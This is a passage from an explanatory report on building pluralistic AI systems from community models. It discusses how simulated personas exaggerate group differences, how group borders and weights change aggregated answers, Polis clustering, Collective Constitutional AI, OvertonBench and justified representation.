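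The models exaggerated the differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the texts 0.052 more offensive than raters did on average, but naming them raised the chat-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but naming women raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Larger models were no better at responding to a profile than smaller ones.

A positive Δ can also be misleading. Before the researchers named any group, the models rated emails as much less polite than people did. Almost any profile raised the ratings, so naming a group usually brought the models closer to that group's answers. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed from the average. A developer can detect this problem by also naming the wrong group. If "answer as a Black woman" and "answer as a White man" improve the match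 with Black women's answers equally, the improvement doesn't show that the model has learned anything specific about Black women.

Developers should also include questions on which groups agree, because a faithful model's answers to them should hardly change when the prompt names a different group. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that models often fail this test. In the United States, for example, the share of people with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in people's answers to this question, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

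The researchers also counted invented divisions, where real groups differ by 10 points or less but the model's versions of them differ by at least 25. On questions from an international values survey, this happened in 28% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in up to 41% with other models. In one case, people with different levels of education differed by under 5 points on whether the government should provide for everyone, but the model showed a gap of 74 points.

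Those figures come from asking the models for one answer per person, which widens gaps between groups. If 55% of one group and 45% of another say yes, a model that always gives the more likely answer will show 100% and 0%. But the models still overstated the influence of demographics when the researchers asked for a probability for each answer.

Standard accuracy scores can miss both exaggerated and flattened differences. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each country's answers lie from the average of all the countries, and divided the result for simulated people by the result for real ones. A score of 100% means the differences are the right size overall. When the prompt gave only a country, scores ranged from 184% to 501%, so the models greatly exaggerated the differences. Detailed invented profiles produced scores of 14% to 59%, so the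 differences were too small. Yet these flattened results had the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence, where lower is better, in six of eight comparisons. The profiles' attributes were not adjusted to each country, which may explain some of the flattening.

This score measures only the size of the differences. A model that reversed the opinions of Wu and Bodhwani's two groups would still score 100%, so developers also need to check the direction of each difference.

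Models can predict some differences between groups. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports that simulated answers correctly predicted which questions would divide groups, and in which direction, for three of the four characteristics tested. The exception was political ideology. In an earlier pilot, the simulation did worse than guessing on ideology, getting the direction right on only 12 of 32 questions.

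All these experiments prompted a general model to imitate a group. A community model trained on a group's own writing might exaggerate less, or more if the most committed members wrote most of the text. Its developer can run the same tests by comparing its answers with those of the larger group's model.

### When to stop dividing

A developer can start with a short list of broad groups and split one only if the split passes these checks, on questions like those the system will face:

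- The survey difference between the proposed subgroups is larger than its margin of error.
- The difference appears again among new respondents. A developer who tests sixty possible splits at the 95% level should expect about three to pass by luck.
- The new model is closer to its subgroup's answers than the existing model is.
- The new models give similar answers where the subgroups agree.

A developer might consider splitting a model of Christian Dutch voters by sex, using survey answers from 200 men and 200 women. The margin of error for the difference between the sexes is about 10 percentage points. A 4-point difference on euthanasia could therefore be due to chance, so the developer should keep one model. That model should still express the disagreement among Christian voters, which doesn't require splitting the group.

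The rule applies most strictly to the distributional mode and to users who ask for a specific group's opinion. An Overton answer doesn't need percentages. If interviews with twenty members of a small religious community reveal a reason that no existing model's output includes, the developer can include it without claiming to know how many members share it.

The most serious objection is that the rule favours people whom pollsters already survey well. A large group can pass the checks with existing data, while a small or poor one may fail because nobody has surveyed its members. The developer would then leave it inside a larger group, and its absence from the list would give researchers less reason to study it.

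Developers can respond by collecting data where it is missing. A survey of 1,000 people would include about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, which gives a margin of error of 31 points for that group. Surveying 400 members would reduce the margin to 5 points, but finding that many through ordinary random sampling would take a survey of 40,000. Recruiting them directly, which pollsters call oversampling, costs far less. Pew Research Center's January 2026 survey included extra Asian adults and extra adults under 30, then weighted both groups back to their true share of the population. Pew also recruited extra Hispanic adults in 2019, Black adults in 2022 and Asian adults in 2023.

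Simulated respondents are a poor substitute for this work. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, simulated totals for common political questions came within 4 points of the real ones, but the error for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. Pew Research Center, a nonprofit that also relies on human respondents, reports that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

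Targeted surveys still need funding and willing respondents. Undocumented migrants, for example, may have good reasons not to tell a stranger who they are. Until better data exist, the developer should record such a group as unmeasured, because its members may disagree with the larger group even if it failed the checks for lack of respondents.

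## How borders and weights change the answer

The combined answer depends on where the developer draws the borders between groups and how much weight each group gets, even if every community model is accurate.

An invented town has 100 residents, of whom 50 are secular, 40 are Christian and 10 are Muslim. A local proposal is supported by 80% of the secular residents, 30% of the Christians and 20% of the Muslims. That is 40, 12 and 2 people, so 54% of the town supports it.

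If an ensemble has a perfect model of each group and weights the groups equally, as *Modular Pluralism* does by default, it outputs the average of 80, 30 and 20, which is 43.3%, so a majority appears as a minority. The table shows the result when the developer redraws the groups. Each split divides a group into halves with the same opinions as the whole.

| Grouping | Equal weights | Weights by population | One vote per group |
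|---|---|---|---|
| Secular, Christian, Muslim | 43.3% yes | 54% yes | No, 2 to 1 |
| Christians split in two | 40% yes | 54% yes | No, 3 to 1 |
| Secular residents split in two | 52.5% yes | 54% yes | Tie, 2 to 2 |
| Christians and Muslims merged | 54% yes | 54% yes | Tie, 1 to 1 |

If *k* equally weighted groups give a combined answer *d*, adding a copy of a group whose own answer is *a* changes the result by

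(a − d) / (k + 1)

For the Christians this is (30 − 43.3) / 4, a drop of 3.3 points. For the secular residents it is a rise of 9.2 points. A developer could lower the figure by separating Catholics from Protestants, or raise it by separating atheists from agnostics. Neither choice would look like manipulation, because both distinctions are real.

The merged grouping gives the right answer under equal weights only because the two remaining groups happen to be the same size. Giving each group one vote is even cruder, because a group that is 51% in favour then counts the same as one that is unanimously in favour.

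*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) uses the term "aggregation-rule authority" for the power to decide how people's preferences are combined, and points out that the preferences themselves do not settle which rule to use. In this town, whoever holds that authority can choose whether the answer is yes or no.

### Why population weights always give 54%

Suppose a group has *n* of the town's *N* residents, and *y* of its members say yes. Its weight is *n*/*N* and its answer is *y*/*n*. Multiplying them gives *y*/*N*, so the group's size cancels out. Adding these products for all the groups gives the total number of yes answers divided by the population, wherever the borders are.

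This also works for uneven splits. If 10 of the Christians are 60% in favour and the other 30 are 20% in favour, population weights still give 54%, while equal weights give 45%.

The result depends on accurate models and on groups that neither overlap nor leave anyone out, and each failure has a cost:

- If the pool omits the Muslims, 52 of the remaining 90 residents say yes, and the ensemble reports 57.8%.
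- If the developer adds a model of the town's ten nurses, nine of whom say yes, without removing them from their other groups, the ensemble counts them twice. It then reports 63 out of 110, or 57.3%.
- If the Muslim model wrongly gives 60% instead of 20%, the total rises to 58%.

The weights must also reflect the people whom the question concerns, so Wu and Bodhwani allow them to vary by question. If a survey asked only parents a question about schools, each group's weight should be its share of parents.

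Population weights also limit what a small group can gain by misrepresenting itself. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) makes this a formal requirement, with a cap on each group's influence through manipulation that is tied to its population share. In the town, the 40-point error in the Muslim model moves the total by 4 points, compared with 13.3 under equal weights.

The main objection is that a small group may have the most at stake. If the proposal is about halal meals in schools, a weight of 10% for Muslims may seem too low. Equal weights would give each Muslim resident five times the influence of each secular one. The United States Senate does something similar on purpose by giving every state two seats. But equal weights produce an average of communities, and readers will probably mistake it for the opinion of the town. It is clearer to report 54% and say separately that 20% of Muslims agree.

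### Clones

Voting theorists have studied a related problem with candidates. Suppose 60% of voters prefer either of two nearly identical candidates to a third. If those voters split 32 to 28, the third candidate wins with 40%. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) proposed a general requirement that rules out this kind of vote splitting. Roughly, adding a near-copy of a candidate should not change the outcome.

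Copying a community in an equally weighted ensemble helps that community, even though copying a candidate in an ordinary election can hurt the candidate's side, because a community model is more like a voter than a candidate. Splitting Christians into two communities is like one person voting under two names. Theorists call a rule that resists this "false-name-proof".

One remedy is to split influence among near-copies. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that a standard method of training on human preferences can give different results when someone adds near-copies of existing answers. Their alternative gives less weight to answers that resemble others.

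*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends the idea to anything whose similarity can be measured, with social media posts as the main case. In the simplest version, each set of duplicates gets an equal share of the influence, which is split among its members. The two Christian halves would then have a sixth each, and the town's result would return to 43.3%.

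This protection matters most when copies are easy to make. With equal weights, a pool of eight Christian models, one secular and one Muslim would give 34%, and further copies would push the figure towards 30%. The method of Berriaud and colleagues limits what near-copies can gain, however many there are. To get past that limit, an attacker has to produce material that is really different.

Protection against clones still doesn't produce the correct 54%, because it counts distinct viewpoints rather than people. It also requires a measure of similarity, which is another way of drawing borders. The Christian and Muslim answers differ by only 10 points, so a measure based on answers might treat the two models as near-copies. If they shared one weight equally, the ensemble's answer would be 52.5%. A measure based on their reasons might treat them as distinct, which would give 43.3%. Berriaud and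 colleagues say that the choice of measure should be transparent and agreed, but they leave open who has to agree to it.

### Mori's theorem

Political scientists call the manipulation of electoral borders gerrymandering. Weighting groups by population does not prevent it if each group passes on only its overall verdict. For example, someone could divide the town into five districts of 20 residents, which would all have equal weight. In three of them, 11 residents say no and 9 say yes. The other two contain the remaining 27 yes voters and 13 no voters. The noes win three districts to two, although 54% of the town says yes.

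Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, asks whether a better rule could avoid this when people rank several options. The theorem considers four requirements:

- Immunity to borders: the final ranking is the same whether the rule combines everyone directly or combines each group first and then the groups. In the second case, each group's ranking counts once for every member. Chambers, in *Consistent representative democracy*, introduced this condition.
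- Efficiency: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the final ranking.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which ranking.
- Neutrality: the rule does not favour any option in advance.

Mori proves that no rule for producing a single ranking can meet all four conditions when there are at least four options. With two options, only one rule meets them, and it declares a tie if even one person disagrees with the others or is indifferent, so it would almost never produce a winner. If people can also show how strongly they prefer one option to another, the impossibility holds with as few as three options.

 

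One of Mori's examples shows the problem using the Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in each person's ranking. Ann puts option X first, Cat puts option Y first, and each ranks all the other options equal. Ben is indifferent between all the options. Counting the three rankings individually gives a tie between X and Y. If Ann and Ben form a group, the group's ranking puts X first, because Ben has no preference that conflicts with Ann's, and it doesn't show that only Ann had a preference. That ranking then counts twice, once for each member, and X beats Y.

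The theorem does not apply to averaging answer shares, because averaging keeps information about how each group's members divide, such as "30% yes", and outputs percentages instead of a ranking. For yes-or-no votes, *An axiomatic theory of political representation* (Chambers, 2009) considers rules that are unaffected by where borders are drawn, treat voters alike and respect unanimity. It proves that the result of such a rule must either correspond one-to-one with the share of yes votes or ignore that share. A population-weighted average corresponds one-to-one with it.

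An ensemble can still give a single answer if it first averages the community models' probabilities. The town's average is 54% yes, so the answer is yes under any borders. If the system instead counts each community model's most likely answer, gerrymandering can again change the result.

### Equal weights in Demographic Pluralism

Population weights did slightly worse than equal weights in an experiment with Demographic Pluralism, the system that builds its groups from public statistics. Wu and colleagues changed only how they combined the groups' predictions. On the full set of poll questions, equal weights gave a smaller distance from the national results with all four main models, but by at most 0.008. With Phi-3.5, the distance was 0.267 for equal weights and 0.275 for population weights. On health and environment questions, equal weights did better with three models and about the same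 with the fourth.

The researchers also tried inverse weights, which favour small groups, and got almost the same results as with equal weights. This similarity is not very informative, because most of the inverse weights are themselves nearly equal. Each is based on one minus the group's population share, and with 32 groups most shares are small. A group with 10% of the population would get an inverse weight of 2.9%, and a group with 1% would get 3.2%.

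Wu and colleagues suggest that equal weights did better because the larger groups' predictions had larger errors. The same thing would happen in the town if the secular model wrongly predicted 100%. Population weights would give 64%, 10 points too high. Equal weights would give 50%, only 4 points too low, because they reduce the faulty model's influence.

The evidence for this explanation is modest. The rank correlation between a group's weight and its error ranged from −0.006 to 0.137, depending on the questions and on how rich the countries were. The clearest difference was on health and environment questions in middle-resource countries, where the error was 20.5% higher for the third of groups with the largest weights than for the third with the smallest.

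"Error" here also means distance from the country's overall opinion, not from the group's own, so a model that perfectly matched the town's secular residents would have an error of 26 points. The population weights were only estimates.

These results don't show that equal weights are fair. The test measured closeness to national polls, which aim to count people equally, and equal weights came closer because they happened to offset some of the models' errors. Better models of large groups could reverse the result. Under equal weights, a group's influence also depends on how the developer divides each attribute. Demographic Pluralism has two age bands, so if it kept every combination of attributes, people aged 65 or over would have half the influence in every country, however few of them there were. Wu and colleagues themselves say that equal weighting is not a universal fairness rule.

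### Choosing who judges what

If a community model learns from members' judgments, a developer can influence it without changing any borders or weights. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) describes how this can be done by choosing which responses each member judges. Suppose Alice tends to call health advice unsafe, Bob tends to call political answers unsafe, and each has time to judge one response. Giving Alice the health response and Bob the political one will probably produce two "unsafe" ratings, while swapping them will probably produce fewer. Both people answer honestly in either case, and counting participants would not reveal the difference.

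The researchers simulated this with existing ratings of chatbot conversations. Each of 104 people judged three items, and each item had three judges with a fixed gender balance. In one test, a model trained on ordinary assignments flagged 16% of new responses as unsafe. When the researchers used people's past judgments to choose who rated what, the figure rose to 72%. The effect was much smaller in another test with different items, where the figure rose from 0% to 5%.

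They also used ratings of hazards in road videos, where they could push a model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100. Fixing half the assignments in advance, by a rule that ignored past judgments, reduced the gap between the two manipulated models from 7.0 points to 2.8. Requiring each person to judge a set mix of content also helped with the videos but had no clear benefit for the chatbot ratings.

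Community models trained only on text avoid this problem, but it can return when a developer asks community members to check the models' answers. A developer who picks which Christians review which answers can make the Christian model look more or less faithful than it is. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that audits record how an organisation assigned people to items and what it knew about them at the time.

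### Overton answers

The Overton mode has no numerical weights, so the main model in effect weights the comments by choosing which to use. *Modular Pluralism* prompts it to comment "with the help of the following passages" but does not instruct it to cover every passage.

The researchers used a separate model to check whether each comment supported at least one sentence of the final answer. About half did overall, but the share was 57.7% for community models trained on Reddit and 44.7% for those trained on news. The researchers suspect that the Reddit comments contained more unusual views. They found no significant difference between left, centre and right, so a developer checking only for political bias would have missed the difference between Reddit and news.

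About a third of the main model's sentences also had no support in any comment, which makes the model an extra contributor outside the pool. Stronger main models tended to include more of the comments and to add more of their own material. These figures don't measure prominence, since a comment counts as included whether it shaped the whole answer or one closing sentence.

Summaries may serve people with minority opinions less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising 1,000 Americans' opinions about tariffs, and another 1,000 about how AI changes life. A model trained on human ratings scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion. Scores were lower for people who thought their view differed from most Americans', by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

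Some of these people were unsure, and their opinions resembled many others. But when the researchers used software to find opinions that were in fact unusual, those also scored lower, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Randomly chosen opinions showed almost no gap. The differences are small, but they are in the same direction, and an Overton answer is supposed to include unusual views.

Splitting a community could affect an Overton answer too. If the main model receives two similar Christian comments, it might give their shared view more space, or it might treat the second as repetition. *Modular Pluralism* does not report a test of this, so an operator has to test it.

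### An audit for borders and weights

An operator can check how much its borders matter by changing them and comparing the answers. It should first run the unchanged system several times on the same questions, to learn how much the answers vary anyway. Then it can make these changes one at a time:

- Duplicate a community model. In the distributional mode, the copy and the original should share the original's weight, and the answer should stay the same.
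- Split a community at random, by training two models on random halves of its texts. The halves should have similar opinions, so a large change in the answer points to a problem with the weights or to models that lack enough text.
- Merge two communities and add their weights together. If the total changes, the merged model has probably lost some of the smaller group's views.
- Shuffle the comments in the Overton mode. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that models may under-represent speakers because of when they speak in a debate. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful effect of order, but the check costs little.

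For Overton answers, the operator should compare which reasons appear and how much space each gets, since the wording will differ every time.

A system that ignored its communities would pass all these tests, so the operator should also remove a group known to disagree with the rest and confirm that the answer changes. Without the secular residents, for example, the town's result should fall from 54% to 28%. If it barely changes, the main model is supplying the answer by itself.

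When a random split or a duplicate changes a percentage by more than the normal variation, the operator should check the weights first. If it has no reliable population figures for setting them, it can publish the range of results from different reasonable groupings. For the town under equal weights, that range would be 40% to 54%, so readers could see that the ensemble does not establish whether a majority is in favour.

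## Letting groups emerge from people's answers

A developer can also ask people for their opinions and group those who answer alike, whatever their religion, country or party, instead of naming groups in advance. The groups then depend on the questions, so someone may be grouped with some people on taxes and with others on euthanasia.

### How Polis groups voters

The best-known tool for this is Polis, an open-source platform for public consultations. An organiser posts short statements, and participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each one. They can also add statements for others to vote on. Organisers in Taiwan used Polis in a consultation on how to regulate Uber.

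The votes form a table with one row per person and one column per statement. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes what the software does with this table:

1. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, because few people vote on everything.
2. It places everyone on a map using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most.
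3. It divides the map into groups by k-means clustering. This method starts with *k* centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.

Grossi notes that the second step uses a method not designed for agree-or-disagree data. The third step can serve people with unusual views badly, because it puts them in the nearest group even if that group's centre is far away.

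The software also chooses the number of groups. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that the software considers only two to five groups, and that it reported exactly two in about three-quarters of the conversations. A result of two groups is therefore weak evidence that a public is divided in two, because the software splits participants into at least two groups even when there isn't much division between them.

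### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and CIP used Polis to collect principles for a language model. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, because the recruitment company's tools did not allow it. They also screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI.

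The researchers supplied 21 statements about how a chatbot should behave, and participants added many more, for a reported total of 1,127. After removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and ones that a model's principles could not affect, the researchers had 275 left. The software sorted the voters into two opinion groups, with 708 people in one and 386 in the other. (These figures add up to 1,094, more than the reported number of participants.)

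To choose among the statements, the researchers multiplied the share of each group that agreed:

score = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

For example, a statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.765. One with 95% in the larger group and 70% in the smaller scores only 0.665, although about 86% of all participants agree with it. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would pass. The researchers chose this cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own list, and did not derive it from any theory of fairness. They then merged and reworded the statements that passed into 75 principles.

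Some statements failed because few people liked them, such as the proposal that "AI should be an ordained minister". Others failed because the groups disagreed, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. For a community ensemble, the statements that divided the groups would be among the most useful, because they show where the system needs more than one view. Huang and colleagues used the groups to filter these statements out, then trained a single model on what remained.

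Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that the public's principles overlapped by about 50% with Anthropic's and put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories tested, and did equally well in mathematics and language. But its answers to American survey questions were slightly less like those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it declined to answer more often. Principles that both groups accept can therefore produce a model that represents neither group well on divisive questions.

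*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, but it protects only the minorities that the software identifies as groups. If a religious minority makes up 5% of group A and rejects a statement that everyone else in the group accepts, agreement in that group is still 95%.

### Viewpoints in OvertonBench

OvertonBench, which tests how many viewpoints a model's answer represents, clusters participants to keep their disagreements visible. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three of 60 questions. For each question, participants wrote their own view in up to 300 characters, rated answers from eight language models, and voted on at least ten views written by other people. The software grouped participants by these votes.

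This version of the method is not limited to five groups. It tries many settings and keeps the one that separates the groups best. It found between 3 and 19 groups for each of the 15 political questions, with an average of 9.6. For the other 45 questions, the average was 7.1.

About 60 people answered each question, so a question with 19 groups averaged about three people per group. Some settings allowed groups of one. Groups that small can show that a viewpoint exists, but not how common it is.

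Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked whether the groups were real. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, and disapproved of 6% and 38% respectively. Some difference was bound to appear because the same votes had formed the groups. A stronger test would compare the groups' votes on statements that the software had not used. The average separation score was 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, which the researchers call moderate.

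A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average of at least 4 out of 5 for representing them. Each of the eight models, all from 2024 and 2025, covered about 35% to 41% of viewpoints after adjustment for question difficulty. Together they covered 69%, counting every viewpoint that at least one model covered. Consulting several models can therefore help, but these general-purpose chatbots together still missed nearly a third of the viewpoints.

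The score depends on how the software divides people into groups. On gun control it found six viewpoints, and about 61% of participants belonged to the group that wanted stricter laws. An answer that satisfied this group and one other would score 2 out of 6, or 33%. If the software had split the large group into two similar ones, both satisfied, the same answer would have scored 3 out of 7, or 43%, which is the problem of clones again. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a score that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, and such a split would not change that score.

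Software can also look for viewpoints in existing text, without asking anyone to vote. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) grouped sentences from readers' book reviews by meaning, then grouped the reviews by the mix of points they made. Some models covered nearly the whole range of views, but rarer views appeared less often than in human reviews. The method excludes sentences that fit no group, so it may discard the rarest views before the comparison.

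### Value profiles

A group defined only by a cluster of votes is hard to describe to a person or a language model. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) uses short descriptions of each person's values in ordinary language. One language model reads a sample of a person's past ratings and writes down the values that might explain them, such as a strong belief in individual liberty. A second model reads only this description and predicts how the person will rate something new. It might predict that someone who values individual liberty will consider refusing a vaccine morally acceptable, and that someone who puts the collective good first will not.

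The researchers measured how much a description helps by comparing prediction errors:

usable information = error with no information about the person − error with the description

They repeated the calculation using the person's actual past ratings instead of the description. On the four largest of their six datasets, the best descriptions kept over 70% of the usable information in those ratings.

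The value profiles were more informative than demographics in four of the five datasets that recorded both. The exception was a survey of American political opinion, where the demographic details included political affiliation. This fits the earlier evidence that demographics predict individual ratings poorly. Value profiles had an advantage in this comparison, though, because each one comes from the person's own ratings in the same kind of task. A developer has no such ratings for a new user, but may know the user's age or country.

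To find groups, Sorensen and colleagues then searched 100 profiles for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings when each person was matched with the closest one. This worked very well in two datasets. Two profiles kept 60% of the usable information about ratings of toxic language and 51% in the political survey, and eight did about as well as an individual profile for each person. In the other two large datasets, on hate speech and moral judgments, the groups kept much less of the information. Either the method missed the best groups or the opinions did not fall into a few types.

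The political survey and the toxicity ratings produced very different kinds of group. In the survey, one group consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the software was not given anyone's political affiliation. A developer who used familiar political labels would have found much the same division. In the toxicity ratings, one group's profile described a high tolerance for offensive words, and another's described sensitivity to possible harm. These groups cut across all the demographic categories, so dividing people by age, gender or country would have missed the main disagreement.

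The software may guess a person's values wrongly, because different values can lead to the same ratings. People may also not want a company to infer their values at all. But a person can read and correct a written profile, unlike a position on a statistical map.

### Justified representation

A developer with a set of possible communities still has to choose which ones to include in the pool. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, offers a minimum standard called justified representation. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021) define it in *Justifying Groups in Multiwinner Approval Voting* for elections in which people can approve as many options as they like. For an ensemble, the options could be community models, and people could approve every model they would accept as representing them.

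With *n* people and *k* places, the rule requires that in every group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve the same option, at least one person approves an option that gets a place.

With 100 people and five places, the threshold is 20 people, so twelve people who all want a Hanafi model have no guarantee of representation, however strongly they feel. With nine places, the threshold falls to 11.1, and the same twelve people are guaranteed representation. A single person would have that guarantee only if there were 100 places. The developer therefore decides which minorities are guaranteed representation when it chooses the number of places.

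The rule guarantees little even to a group that meets the threshold. Suppose that the 100 people form five blocs of 20, each with its own favourite option, and that one person in each bloc also approves option Y. A pool containing Y and four options that nobody approves satisfies the rule, because every bloc contains someone who approves Y, even though the other 95 people approve nothing in the pool. Some stronger versions of the rule entitle larger groups to more places.

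The standard is also often easy to meet. Elkind and colleagues prove that if people approve options at random and there are enough voters, almost any selection meets it. With ten places to fill, four options are usually enough. For example, suppose each person has a 24% chance of approving any given option. The probability that someone approves a particular unselected option but none of the four selected ones is 0.24 × 0.76⁴, or about 8%. A group needs 10% of the population to have a claim, so in a large population no unselected option is likely to have enough such supporters.

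Real opinions are not random, and the rule is stricter when people form separate blocs. If each of the five blocs approved only its own favourite, a pool with five places would have to include all five favourites. Satisfying the rule is therefore some evidence of fair treatment in a sharply divided population, but very little evidence in one where most people would accept many of the options.

### Writing the options and estimating group sizes

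Justified representation only covers options that somebody has proposed. A group of 30 people with a common outlook has no claim to representation if none of the options expresses that outlook. Generative social choice, which Procaccia and others introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write the missing options. The model reads people's opinions, drafts statements that many of them might endorse, and predicts how strongly each person would endorse each one.

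To choose five statements that represent 100 people, the system looks for a statement that about 20 of them would endorse strongly. It adds this statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the other 80. The researchers proved that the finished list meets a form of justified representation if the model makes no mistakes. Real models do make mistakes, so in practice the guarantee depends on how accurate their predictions are.

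There is some evidence that people prefer lists chosen by such rules. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which people in a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a social choice algorithm than by one from Polis.

A distributional answer also requires knowing how large each group is. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes population-proportional alignment, which estimates group sizes from people's choices between pairs of answers, without recording who they are. The method treats everyone with the same favourite answer as a group.

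Suppose that 55% of people prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer A to C, and 60% prefer B to C. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers it to both B and C, so A's group can be at most 55% of the population. By the same reasoning, B's group is at most 45% and C's at most 30%. The method gives each answer a share proportional to its group's maximum size, here about 42%, 35% and 23%.

These shares are rough estimates. In this example, A's group could be anywhere from 25% to 55% of the population and the three comparisons would come out the same. If the developer can ask people directly for their favourite answer, it should do that instead. The method is more useful for the large collections of paired comparisons that AI companies already have, where nobody recorded which groups the raters belonged to.

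### What the groups depend on

The statements that people vote on can determine which groups appear. Eva and Finn want lower taxes, while Gita and Hugo want higher ones. Eva and Gita support euthanasia, while Finn and Hugo oppose it. If eight of ten statements are about taxes and two are about euthanasia, Eva disagrees with Finn on two statements and with Gita on eight, so the software puts her with Finn. If eight are about euthanasia and two are about taxes, it puts her with Gita, even though nobody's opinions have changed.

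Organisers strongly influence this mix. In the conversations that Gelauff studied, they typically wrote 23 statements before voting began and rejected about 45% of those that participants submitted. The software also influences the mix by showing some statements more often. Under its usual formula, a statement whose ten votes are all "agree" gets 121 times the priority of one whose ten votes are all "disagree", all else being equal. A statement that only a minority supports may therefore collect too few votes to reveal that minority. Wu and Bodhwani make the more general point that any set of viewpoints depends on who proposed them, who judged them and how the judges' disagreements were handled.

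The number of groups also changes the outcome. Under the scoring rule in Collective Constitutional AI, a statement that 86% of every group agrees with scores 0.74 with two groups, above the cut-off, and 0.64 with three, below it. Huang and colleagues set their cut-off to obtain a certain number of ideas, so an equal fall in every score would not have changed their selection. But a third group with different opinions could have changed which statements scored highest.

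The groups may not be stable either. Polis updates them continually as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the final groups depend partly on the order of events. When Gelauff recalculated them from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards. Gelauff does not claim the new numbers are more correct, but could not reproduce the original groups from the published data. If an ensemble used such groups as its communities, an outsider could not check who belonged to them.

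A developer can test for these problems by repeating the analysis with a random half of the statements and with different numbers of groups, then counting how many pairs of people stay in the same group. If most pairs separate, the groups are too unstable to put in a pool. If two groups appear in every variation and a third appears only sometimes, the developer has reasonable evidence for the first two.

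### Groups without members

In Brubaker's terms, the 386 people in the smaller Collective Constitutional AI group were a category, and one that existed only in a calculation. They had not joined anything, most had never met, and they had no name or spokesperson. If a developer trained a model to represent them, nobody could authorise it on the group's behalf or object that it misrepresented the group. The former prisoners in the Second Life Project could do both, because they wrote their constitution together.

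Defenders of clustering can reply that named communities have a worse problem. Developers who use a list of religions and nationalities sort people into identities that they or officials chose, and then assume people think accordingly. Sorensen and colleagues add that people do not choose where they are born, but can to some extent choose their values. It may therefore be fairer to represent people by values they endorse on reflection than by a group they never chose to join.

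However, the software assigns people to clusters without giving them a choice, just as an official would. People can also dispute a label such as "Catholic" more easily than a position on a map of votes, because they understand what the label means.

Clusters are most useful for an Overton answer, because the system can describe a view without claiming to speak for a community. The distributional mode needs larger clusters, drawn from a representative sample. Clusters help little with steering unless the developer gives each one a readable description, such as a value profile, because no user will ask for the opinion of a group identified only by a letter.

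A cluster also provides very little text for training a community model like the ones Feng and colleagues built. Ten people who each write 300 characters produce about a page. The developer would instead have to describe the group to a general model and check its output for stereotypes.

Clustering and named communities can correct each other. A developer can start with a list of known communities, cluster people's answers to the questions its system will face, and look for disagreements that the list misses. It can then show people the description of their cluster and ask whether it matches their views. If most of them reject the description, the developer should not use it. If they recognise it, some may be willing to review the model's answers, which would give the group a few members who can object.

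## Whether to include fringe and harmful groups

Some communities that ask for a model will hold views that most people find strange or frightening. Operators need to distinguish fringe groups, whose views few people hold, from harmful groups, which advocate violence or deny others equal standing. The Samaritans, an ancient religious community in Israel and the West Bank, have fewer than a thousand members and threaten nobody. Supporters of racial segregation, by contrast, made up most of the white population in the American South of the 1950s.

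### The limits of a rule against malice

*Modular Pluralism* concedes that community ensembles are dual-use, able to do good or harm, and that hateful fringe communities might seek representation too. It proposes excluding models "specially engineered for malicious purposes".

That rule depends on the builder's purpose, which often doesn't match the harm a model can do:

- A white nationalist forum trains a model on its members' posts because it wants an accurate representation, as any other community might. The model is faithful and still produces racist text.
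- A university trains a model on the same posts to help moderators recognise racist arguments. Its purpose is good, but the model is just as capable of writing propaganda.
- A developer collects posts from a football forum without noticing that many are abusive. Nobody intended any harm.
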